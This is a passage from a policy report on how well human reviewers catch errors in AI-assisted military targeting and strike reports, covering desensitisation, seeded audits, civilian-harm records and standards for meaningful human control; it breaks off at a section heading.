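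A reviewer usually sees one person at a time, often in close-up, so the experiments with one child and two give no reason to expect numbness. If anything, they suggest a strong reaction to each clip. The claim about the 88th life is more relevant to reviewers. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* describes this form of numbing as insensitivity to one death among many, and a reviewer who knows that 900 similar clips arrived that day may see each death as one among many. But the donors were deciding whether to help living children, while a reviewer is judging a strike that has already happened, often on an enemy soldier. Experiments on repeated exposure resemble the reviewer's work more closely.

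### Whether a blunted reviewer makes more mistakes

Some people regard unease as a useful warning. A reviewer disturbed by a man's raised hands may stop the clip and ask for the uncut recording, while one who feels nothing may accept the report.

The best evidence that desensitisation affects judgement comes from Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. For 15 days they texted news headlines to 607 people, including false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the 16th day, participants rated these false headlines alongside new ones. The repeated headlines made them less angry, and they judged the conduct slightly less unethical (79.4 out of 100, against 80.9 for new headlines). They also thought the repeated headlines were more likely to be true (51.1 against 47.3). The first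 few repetitions had the largest effect.

With repetition, the same people became slightly less angry and slightly more inclined to believe what they read. But the effects were small, and the lower anger did not clearly cause the greater belief. Participants also saw identical text each time, whereas a reviewer mostly reads about different deaths.

Repetition can make claims more believable to professionals too. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) showed COVID-19 headlines to 199 moderators and asked how interesting they were. When the moderators later judged accuracy, they rated 48.5% of the headlines they had already seen as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, asking them to judge accuracy when they first saw the headlines removed the effect for false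 ones. Lin and colleagues did not measure emotion, so a reviewer might doubt a familiar claim less without being desensitised. Strike review could easily adopt the same remedy. A reviewer who sees "rocket launcher" on a nomination, and will see it again on the strike report, could be asked the first time whether the picture supports it.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* cites studies in which medical staff were less accurate at recognising expressions of pain. Dirupo and colleagues suggest that staff may also underestimate pain because seeing severe suffering every day changes their idea of what counts as extreme, or because some suspect patients of exaggerating. A strike reviewer could similarly come to see a crawling man as lightly wounded because so many others looked worse.

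The opposing view is that strong emotion narrows attention and calm helps people see accurately. Distress can make someone stop looking. Two of the police staff described looking away from the material or wanting to, and a reviewer who looks away for two seconds of a twelve-second clip may miss the evidence. A weaker reaction need not mean less careful viewing. Kelly and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten other people who watched the same film clips. The viewers kept their gaze on the important part of the picture more than 70% of the time, and this share did not fall as the clips went on. They were not looking for errors, though.

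Two experiments on moderation measured both mood and accuracy. In *HateBuffer*, the 80 participants were right about 75% to 80% of the time whichever wording they read, and those who read the milder versions caught slightly more of the hateful comments. But the milder wording did not improve their mood, so the result provides little evidence about how calmer reviewers perform. In the greyscale experiment, 76 working moderators viewed images in colour for two weeks and in greyscale for two more, with no loss of accuracy. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, report that greyscale increased positive feelings but did not reduce negative ones. Blurring, which another 37 moderators tried, reduced positive feelings. Lewitzka and colleagues' own experiments cannot settle how mood affects accuracy, because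 they excluded participants who made too many mistakes.

Both views may be right, but about different errors. Unease could plausibly help a reviewer notice a possible surrender or an attack on a wounded man, because the disturbing detail is also the evidence. It would not help with the lorry carrying irrigation pipes, where the clip ends in a flash and shows no body. It could also mislead, since a lawful strike in close-up may be more upsetting than an unlawful one filmed from far away. In signal detection terms, desensitisation might raise a reviewer's threshold for flagging a report, while severe distress might make the reviewer less able to tell right reports from wrong ones.

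### A study that could settle it

No published study appears to have tracked both fading emotional responses and missed errors in the same reviewers, whether they check strike reports or social media posts. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that even studies following moderators over time are scarce.

A suitable study would recruit new reviewers and randomly assign them to one of two queues for six months. One queue would consist mainly of strikes on people, and the other of strikes on drones and empty vehicles. Every month, both groups would judge the same set of old reports, for which investigators had already established the truth from independent evidence. Some reports would contain a wrong label, and others would show a possible surrender or a civilian. Researchers would record each reviewer's skin conductance, ratings of unpleasantness, viewing time, requests for more evidence and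 final decision.

If desensitisation causes misses, the first group should react less and miss more, and misses should tend to rise most among the reviewers whose reactions faded most. If both groups get worse together, fatigue or boredom is a better explanation. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show whether unease helps only with possible war crimes. Researchers could then move the first group to the other queue for a month to see whether their reactions and accuracy recovered.

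The study would need each group to judge about 350 wrong reports to distinguish a miss rate of 30% from one of 40%, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The study would also expose people to violent footage, so researchers should recruit staff who would be doing the work anyway and let them leave the study at any time.

### Points, slang and leaderboards

Reviewers in Ukraine work within ePoints, a system that assigns points to deaths. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran it, told the BBC that it was partly about motivation: "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." A soldier called Dymytro objected to "turning everything into profit", including "our own damned death".

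Ukraine's drone forces also publish their results on a web page that lists each unit's confirmed hits and refreshes about every five minutes (Kyiv Independent, *'Online Killboard'*). Their commander, Robert Brovdi, advertises the page in posts that call Russian soldiers "worms". In November 2025 he wrote that his forces had "buried" the month's first thousand in four days.

Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* describes a duty officer who watches 16 to 18 video feeds in a control room. After seeing a bomb hit a Russian soldier, the officer nodded and remarked on how close it had landed. The team celebrated briefly and moved on. This could be desensitisation, professional focus or relief, since the soldier had been creeping towards Ukrainian positions. According to the headline, staff at the post see Russian soldiers as "prey", but nobody quoted in the article uses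 that word.

These accounts, which come from commanders and crews rather than reviewers, show that scores and slang are in use, but not that either dulls anyone's feelings. Points can also give crews a reason to notice a surrender. One of the Kyiv analysts told the BBC that a captured soldier was worth ten times as many points as a dead one.

*HateBuffer* cites research in which euphemisms reduced the emotional intensity of a message, though this evidence does not cover insults. Official terms such as "eliminated" might therefore affect reviewers as much as insults such as "worms" do. A review form could avoid both by asking for a plain description, such as "a man lies still after the explosion". The office could also hide point values and running totals until the reviewer has decided. Nobody has tested these changes on strike reviewers, but they would take little effort and would not remove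 anything a reviewer needs.

### Signs a supervisor could observe

No single sign is enough to identify desensitisation. Moderators described in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) try to stay emotionally distant from what they see at work while still reacting to distressing events elsewhere. A supervisor, who sees them only at work, could mistake this healthy distance for desensitisation.

| What the supervisor notices | What else could explain it | What to check next |
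|---|---|---|
| Jokes about the dead | Coping (seven of the 22 police staff mentioned humour), or fitting in | Whether the person still flags doubtful clips |
| Less time spent on clips that show people | Practice, a backlog, clearer footage, or avoidance of painful images | Whether time on other clips has fallen as much |
| Fewer reports of possible surrenders | Fewer such clips, or commanders who ignored earlier reports | What a colleague decides about the same clips |
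| No visible reaction to a clip that upset others | Trained calm, exhaustion, or numbness caused by PTSD | What the person noticed, and whether they want to see a clinician |
| Slang for the dead in written reports | Copying commanders, or dehumanisation | How the person describes casualties on their own side |
| Shorter, vaguer descriptions | Fatigue, burnout, or a form with too little space | Whether the descriptions improve after several days off |

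Supervisors can learn more from changes in one reviewer over time than from comparing reviewers, because some are reserved from their first day. A reviewer's decisions are also better evidence than their manner. A supervisor has little reason to doubt the judgement of a reviewer who jokes about the dead but still asks for the uncut recording when a man raises his hands. If a polite and serious reviewer has stopped asking for uncut recordings in such cases, the supervisor should find out why.

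## Measuring how many errors the review catches

Watching one reviewer for signs of change will not show a supervisor whether a whole office approves reports by habit. The rejection rate, the share of reports that reviewers turn down, is also a poor guide, although an auditor will probably start with it because it is easy to calculate.

Suppose two offices each check 1,000 reports and correctly reject four. In the first office the software made five errors, so the reviewers missed one. In the second it made 40, so they missed 36. Both offices have a rejection rate of 0.4%. An auditor could tell them apart by slipping 60 reports with known errors into each queue. If reviewers caught these as often as they catch real errors, the first office would catch 48 and the second six.

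A high rejection rate can mislead too. In the earlier 1,000-report example, most of the reports the careful reviewer flagged were correct. If managers set a quota for rejections, reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few reports at random. The rate is most useful when it changes. If it halves in a month when the software, targets and footage quality stay the same, the reviewers have probably become less critical.

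### Seconds per decision

Timing can show that a review was inadequate. A reviewer who accepts a twelve-second clip after five seconds has not watched it to the end at normal speed. But a long review time does not show that the review was good, because the reviewer may have answered the phone with the report open. Some quick decisions are sound, such as rejecting an obvious duplicate.

The average review time can look adequate even when most reviews are rushed. If a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each of 90 reports and 510 seconds on each of another ten, the average is 60 seconds. An auditor should look at the full spread of times and count the decisions that took less time than the clip lasts. If managers punish fast decisions, reviewers will learn to wait before pressing the button, so it is better to use the times to choose which decisions to re-examine.

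### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the same report without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but careless reviewers can score higher on it than careful ones. Two reviewers who accept every report agree 100% of the time, while two who each perform like the careful reviewer in the 1,000-report example, and make their mistakes independently, agree only about 90% of the time.

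The errors that each person finds are more useful. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 reports, each finds 14 errors that investigators later confirm, and ten of these are the same. Together they have found 18 errors. If they work independently, the estimated total is 14 × 14 ÷ 10, or about 20, so they both missed about two. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

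The estimate will be too low if reviewers tend to find the same errors easy or hard to spot. It also cannot include errors that neither reviewer could have seen, such as a wrong label on an image too coarse to check.

### Seeded tests

Airports have long tested X-ray screeners during ordinary work with a method called threat image projection. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or passes the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional and whether the screener caught it. The software records each result, and over time managers can calculate how often screeners catch threats when they don't know which bags are tests.

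Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used four months of such results to study workload. Screeners caught fewer of the fictional threats on longer shifts with many bags per minute, and the decline began within the first ten minutes of those shifts. A strike-review office could similarly use seeded tests to find out how many reports its staff can check before they start missing errors.

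Inserted images test only the person looking at the screen. Undercover tests, in which someone carries a mock weapon through a checkpoint, also test the equipment and procedures, and the results can be far worse. ABC News reported in 2015 that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. Similarly, an office that tests its reviewers only by changing a label in a finished report will not learn whether they would notice a missing clip or a mission that nobody logged.

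#### Choosing the errors

The seeded errors should resemble the errors that matter. Ukraine's December 2024 correction suggests three kinds: duplicates, deaths that the video does not show, and intact vehicles recorded as destroyed. The test should also include wrong labels and possible surrenders. An auditor should report a catch rate for each kind, because an office that catches every duplicate could miss every surrender and still have a good overall score.

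Old errors are convenient to use as seeds, but somebody has already caught them, so they may be easier to spot than the errors still in the records. A test made only from them could exaggerate the catch rate. The auditor therefore needs to include some errors that investigators discovered only after a reviewer had accepted the report. An old clip with a new date may also fail to match the mission log, and reviewers will learn to spot the mismatch, so every seed needs a matching log entry.

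Seeded errors should also be rare, or the prevalence effect will make reviewers look better in the test than they are in ordinary work. An office of 93 reviewers who each check 360 reports a week could give each person one seeded error a week and still collect 93 results weekly. The test also needs to include reports that investigators have confirmed as correct, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

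#### Keeping seeds out of the war

A seeded report must never trigger an attack or enter casualty records. Every weapon system and casualty database should refuse any report without a live authorisation code, and seeds should never be given one. This is safer than marking seeds with a hidden tag so that other systems ignore them, because a program might drop the tag when it copies the file. If something goes wrong with the codes, a real report may be delayed, but a fictional one cannot go through. Someone outside the review team should also count the seeds in and out each day. If 60 went in and 59 came out, the office should stop releasing reports until it finds the missing one.

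These precautions may be enough for strike reports. For nominations, it is safest to run the test on a copy of the system with no connection to any weapon. Reviewers may realise it is an exercise and take more care than usual, so the office should treat the result as the best performance it can expect. Nobody should put a fictional threat on the screen of a supervisor who is watching live drones, because it could distract them from a real one.

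After seeing a seed (a planted test report), reviewers may ask for another drone to fly over the site, or may believe that they have just approved an attack on a school. The system should therefore intercept every request that follows a seed and tell the reviewer at once that the report was a test. Violent seeds should count towards the daily limit on violent clips.

### What the samples can establish

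If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%. Seeding another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the auditor should also report a 95% confidence interval, which here is about 57% to 80%. If reviewers catch 168 of 240, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 64% to 75%.

A few seeded errors are not enough to judge one reviewer's accuracy. Suppose each of 20 reviewers gets three, and all of them catch 70% of errors in the long run. About four of the 20 will miss at least two of their three by chance, and a manager who disciplined those four would be punishing people who are as accurate as their colleagues.

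The catch rate helps estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 reports and find 140 errors that investigators confirm. If they catch 70% of errors, there were about 200 in total, so they missed about 60. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 57% to 80%, they could have missed between about 35 and 105. This estimate works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to catch as real ones.

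An auditor can also re-examine a random sample of accepted reports. If the auditor checks 300 and finds no errors, there may still be errors among the rest. By the rule of three, when a random sample of *n* reports contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 1%. The rule works because, if 1% of acceptances were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

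At Ukraine's June volume of about 200,000 confirmed strikes a month, a rate just below 1% would still allow up to 2,000 wrong ones.

| Random acceptances checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Wrong reports possible among 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The figures in the table hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only 70% of them and finds none in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or nearly 2,900 wrong reports a month. The audit therefore needs better evidence than the original review had. If finding and examining that evidence takes an hour per report, 300 reports will take one auditor 50 six-hour shifts.

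### Why findings from the ground are scarce

Independent evidence from the ground can reveal errors that no reviewer could have seen on screen. If the office links investigators' findings at a site to the original strike report, it can count the errors that the review missed and show the reviewer what went wrong.

Few strikes get this kind of check. The site may be on the front line or under enemy control. People may have buried the dead and cleared the rubble, and if several forces were attacking the area, a crater may not show whose weapon made it. Investigators also tend to hear about strikes whose survivors have a phone and someone to call. The strikes they examine are not a random sample, so an armed force cannot apply the error rate among them to the rest.

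Different methods can produce very different counts. The Pentagon used no site visits or interviews when it counted 153 civilians killed in US operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm, counted at least 258. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 incidents, so its figure may rise.

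The gap may be harder to close for the war in Iran. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), Bowman says that scores of incidents, many of them Israeli strikes, deserve at least an initial review. The number of US civilian-harm specialists had fallen from more than 150 to about two dozen, and a proposal to raise it to about 70 was awaiting the defence secretary's signature. Military Times reports that at the congressional hearing in September, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He proposed after-action reviews to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets.

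### The Pentagon inspector general's review

The Pentagon had a plan for collecting such evidence. The plan, published in 2022, set 11 objectives and 133 actions for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm, with a deadline of the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives.

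By February 2025 the programme had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, according to the main text of the report, although an appendix lists six and five. Then two senior officials proposed cutting or closing parts of the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but staff left or moved to other jobs, the steering committee stopped meeting and the Army stopped paying for a new database of civilian-harm incidents.

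The database matters most for measuring review because it would have held incident reports and lessons in one standard format. It was due to open in October 2025, and the main text describes it as on track before the funding stopped. But according to the appendix, users who tested it had found it unusable, so restoring the funding might not be enough.

Two other gaps would make it hard to compare error rates. The DoD Inspector General found no standard level of confidence for identifying a target before an attack. If one command attacks when it is fairly sure and another waits until it is almost certain, their error rates will differ even if their reviewers are equally good. The Inspector General also found no minimum standard for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. The Joint Staff disputed the first criticism, arguing that the plan required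 only consistent wording in military doctrine. The Inspector General's separate report on the wording, *Management Advisory*, is classified.

The plan's progress records had the same weakness as a strike report that nobody checks against outside evidence. Parts of the department reported their own progress through a software tool, and one official called the tool's data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked supporting documents, but officials refused to let the inspectors use the tool. The department had also disagreed with a 2024 recommendation from congressional auditors to set measures for the plan's effects, so it could count completed actions without knowing whether they protected anyone.

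Critics disagree about how far to trust the inspector general. A former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage (The Intercept, 2026). Just Security says that the new inspector general's earlier ties to the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's independence, but that many of the report's findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The Army secretary told Congress that reorganisation explained some of the disruption (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026).

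That month, the US commander in charge of the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept. A database could have matched each allegation to a strike and shown investigators where to look, though it would not have corroborated the reports on its own.

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant might help a small team search through allegations, but it will not provide independent evidence if it relies on the military's own strike records.

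### How Britain records civilian harm

British records show how a lack of evidence can make errors seem absent. In 2019 the Ministry of Defence said that its strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed or injured 4,315 enemy fighters and one civilian. The New Arab reported that the figures came from aerial photographs and video. Amnesty International's *UK Ministry of Defence says only one civilian killed in its operations* (2019) called the claim unbelievable, given the heavy bombing of crowded cities.

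The ministry has correctly stressed that having evidence of one civilian death does not mean only one happened, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021) says that Britain demands stronger evidence than its allies before accepting that a civilian died. The United States recorded 15 civilian deaths in three strikes that the ministry confirmed as British. According to the London Review of Books, US records contain no coalition strike matching the one death Britain accepts.

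Outside investigators have looked for civilian deaths that the Ministry of Defence's reviews may have missed. Airwars' *Year-long investigation identifies dozens of civilians killed in likely UK strikes* compared British statements with the US-led coalition's own assessments of civilian harm and found 41 possible matches. Eight remained after several people graded each match for confidence. The ministry declined to examine the evidence in detail and said it had seen nothing to indicate civilian casualties. Forces News reports that it gave a similar answer when the charity Action on Armed Violence claimed that nine British strikes had probably killed at least 29 civilians. Neither investigation proves its count, but these cases were the obvious place for the ministry to start if it wanted to measure how many errors its reviews miss.

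The UK Ministry of Defence has since acknowledged some of the problem. In April 2026 it published a summary of an independent study, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), but it will not publish the full study. According to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026), the study found no central register of civilian-harm incidents or allegations, no formal system for tracking harm and no formal procedure for investigating it. The study recommended creating a tracking system and an investigation procedure. It did not explicitly recommend a register, though a tracking system would presumably include one.

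Airwars says a tribunal case revealed that an elected minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before the ministry publishes it. A minister has a political interest in the outcome. Military staff may have an interest too, so the decision would be more credible if someone outside both groups made it and gave written reasons.

### What an audit needs from the logs

None of these measures will work if the system keeps only the final decision, because an auditor needs to reconstruct what the reviewer saw and did.

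| What the system should record | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| The report as it appeared, with the label, confidence score and software version | Whether the reviewer could have caught the error |
| When the reviewer opened the report, played each clip and decided | Whether the decision took less time than the clip |
| Which other sources the reviewer opened | Whether they looked at independent evidence |
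| Their answer before and after seeing the software's label | How often they abandoned a correct answer |
| Any warning, and who dismissed it | Whether staff ignored signs of old intelligence |
| Whether a person decided or the time ran out | Which attacks went ahead by default |
| How many reports were waiting | Whether misses rise with the backlog |
| Later findings about the strike | Which acceptances were misses |

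The system should add later findings without overwriting the original entry, because overwriting it would erase both the error and the evidence that the reviewer missed it. Someone outside the review office should hold a copy of the record, because the office and the software's supplier may both have reasons to want it to show few errors.

An auditor can't always tell from logs of the reviewer's actions why the software acted as it did. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that people may be unable to reconstruct why a complex AI system made a recommendation, according to Military Times. Saving the exact input, output and software version at least lets an auditor run the case again. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon record in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. The Pentagon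 could do that only if someone had logged, before each strike, which parts of the nomination came from software.

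## Deciding whether the review is meaningful human oversight

A log can record that an officer kept a nomination open for 20 seconds and then accepted it. Whether that review gave a person control over the attack depends on what control requires. Campaigners, philosophers, armed forces and diplomats have proposed answers. None includes a minimum review time or a maximum share of missed errors, but the answers overlap enough to support a test that an office could use.

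### What the main standards require

Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, holds that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. It introduced that phrase to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Its paper *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) lists four requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon, the intended result and the surroundings; timely human judgement and the ability to intervene in time; and accountability. The group also wants the rules to treat a weapon as autonomous if it needs only "nominal human input" after activation. A drone would therefore still count as autonomous if a supervisor only pressed a key every few minutes to keep it flying.

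*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the American defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes a standard that many existing weapons could meet. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must also have made effective control possible. Horowitz and Scharre do not require operators to have a live view of the target at the moment of impact, noting that soldiers have used weapons without one since the catapult.

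In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. On this account, a person who authorises a strike can still lack meaningful control over it. The invented strike on the irrigation lorry fails the tracking condition because the reason for attacking was a rocket launcher that wasn't there. It probably fails the tracing condition too if nobody in the chain knew that the software could confuse pipes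 with launch tubes.

The Pentagon's policy is vaguer. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It also requires rigorous testing, training and written procedures, but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from the 2012 version instead of clarifying it. The flexibility has a purpose, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to deliberate than officers planning to bomb a building. But an inspector who found officers approving targets in 20 seconds would struggle to show that they had broken the rule.

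The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which arguably include software that only proposes targets. The Pentagon was due to update the directive by early September 2026, but no revised version appears to be public. Military Times still cited the 2023 text when it reported on that month's congressional hearing. Allied governments use other phrases, such as Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three official wordings among Australia's partners and argues that all three rest on the same law.

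The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, focuses on a weapon's effects. Its delegate told a meeting in Geneva in early September 2026 that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. People must instead control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. (This statement and other delegates' remarks from that session come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition.)

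The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two firm limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The limits would therefore reduce the number of judgements that go out of date before the weapon arrives. They would not have saved the lorry driver, because a rocket launcher is military by nature, and software that mistook his lorry for one could have attacked it while following the rule.

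### What states agreed in Geneva

States have been negotiating a common standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted elements for a possible agreement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the chair's summary. The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and set out how people exercise that control and judgment.

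Delegates argued over the order of those words. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel said readers might take this to mean continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan preferred the phrase because "control" without "human" in front might include a machine's control over itself.

A dispute about timing mattered more for supervisors. The chair had proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway objected that a decision before launch would then be enough, although the law also requires constant care and a new assessment when circumstances change. It supported an Irish proposal that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement. Singapore thought this impossible in air defence,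 where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control. When the law requires a judgement, someone must be able to act on it at that moment. A drone supervisor who sees pipes labelled as tubes would therefore need a working stop button.

The text lost some provisions that would have helped reviewers. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened it, and it lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The day before adoption, the chair was apparently still trying to keep the last four by clarifying what they meant, because some delegations did not accept them as agreed legal terms (United Nations transcript). An auditor would miss traceability most,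 since it concerns whether anyone can reconstruct how a system reached its output.

The Geneva text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, before the group adopted the text the chair distinguished between aiming a weapon at a particular formation that the attackers have identified and aiming it at a category of targets from which the system makes its own choice. Approving "any launcher in this valley" therefore does not take a weapon outside the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction. But software that only nominates targets for a person to approve normally falls outside both definitions, and the best-documented problems with human review, in Gaza and at Minab, involved software of this kind.

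The text is also not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct control. In November, the treaty's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. But the forum works by consensus, and WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, notes that one country can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. In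 the meantime, an armed force will have to set its own standard for judging whether its review is good enough.

### A six-part test

The following test combines the requirements that recur in these standards and adds proof that the reviewers catch errors, which the standards mostly leave out. Anna Mysyshyn came close to asking for such proof at the September hearing. She said that testing should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system and whether others can trace its decisions.

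| Part | What the reviewer needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Independent evidence for the claim under review, and a list of the software's known mistakes | Ask what the reviewer would see if the label were wrong |
| Time | Enough for every required check, even on a busy day | Compare the busiest shift's logs with the time that full checks take |
| Competence | The skill to tell right from wrong when the evidence is there, and knowledge of the relevant law | Set cases with the software's label hidden |
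| Authority to refuse | The power to reject or hold without permission or punishment | Follow up what happened to people who refused |
| Effect on the outcome | A refusal that stops the attack in time | Trace recent refusals to what the weapons did next |
| Proof | A measured catch rate for each important kind of error | Use seeded tests and later findings from the ground |

A reviewer has to pass all six parts, because a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. A supervisor with excellent video, plenty of time, long training, full authority and a good record in trials passes five parts, but has no control over a drone that has lost its radio link.

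Other people can supply some of what the reviewer needs. An officer might approve an attack on a building in 20 seconds because an analyst spent three hours the previous night checking recent images and the list of occupants, so the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Britain and Canada argued similarly in Geneva that control can take several forms and need not all happen at one moment. But to satisfy the tracing condition, someone must be able to name the analyst and show what they checked for this target, rather than give a general assurance that the process is thorough.

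No standard sets the share of errors that reviewers must catch for their review to count as meaningful oversight. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and approvers catch 70% of the wrong ones, six wrongful attacks go ahead. Measurement can establish that number, but not whether it is acceptable. A commander should decide that before seeing the results. Commanders should also say in advance what they will do if the catch rate falls too low, such as suspending the software or slowing the attacks.

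Outsiders will also want proof that human review is meaningful. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that AI can speed up targeting so much that it becomes hard to tell whether a person exercised meaningful discernment before a strike. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments. Armed forces have good reasons to keep individual cases secret, but they could publish a catch rate without revealing any of them.

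### Three control rooms

The table applies the test to an officer who approves nominations in 20 seconds, a supervisor who can stop drones in flight, and a reviewer who opens the report after the strike. The officer's example is based on the disputed testimony about Lavender.

| Part | Twenty-second approval | Supervision with a stop button | Review after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Fails if the officer sees only the nomination | Passes while the video is live and sharp | Passes only with independent evidence |
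| Time | Too short to question the label | May pass for one drone, fails if several arrive together | Passes if the office has enough staff |
| Competence | Unknown | Requires practice at stopping attacks | Requires practice with right and wrong reports |
| Authority to refuse | Exists formally | Passes if the supervisor can stop first and explain later | Covers the report, perhaps not the software |
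| Effect on the outcome | Complete | Ends when the link fails or it is too late to turn away | None on this strike |
| Proof | None published | Requires trials with wrong targets | Easiest to obtain |

The officer has the most power over the outcome but still fails to provide meaningful oversight, because they cannot discover that the software has marked the wrong man.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that when software turns raw data into a ready-made target profile, it removes the context a person needs to judge whether the target is lawful, so that person's approval gives the impression of due care without the substance. She does not object to software that only displays information and leaves people to decide who or what is a target.

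Her argument is persuasive for officers who see only the profile, but it does not hold for all such software. A profile does not stop an officer from opening the intelligence behind it. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials examined the intelligence about its cargo and called off the boarding. Meaningful review depends on whether the officer can open the material, has time to read it and has to do so before approving.

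Whether a supervisor passes the test can change within minutes. As an earlier section showed, a supervisor may have time to judge one approaching drone's target, but not the targets of two that arrive together. An armed force should therefore apply the test to the busiest moment it is willing to allow, because an average would hide the cases in which nobody was in control.

A supervisor's authority to stop attacks is easy to overestimate. A written order may allow the supervisor to stop any attack, but if each lost drone counts against the unit and wrongful strikes rarely come to light, the supervisor will learn to hesitate before stopping one. It would help if stopping an attack led to fewer lost drones. For example, the drone could circle and wait for a second opinion instead of crashing, where its battery and the enemy's defences allow.

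The reviewer in the last room may have the best evidence and the most time, but cannot pass the fifth part of the test for this strike. An armed force should not describe this work as human control of the attack, however well staff do it.

### Whether later review can control the system

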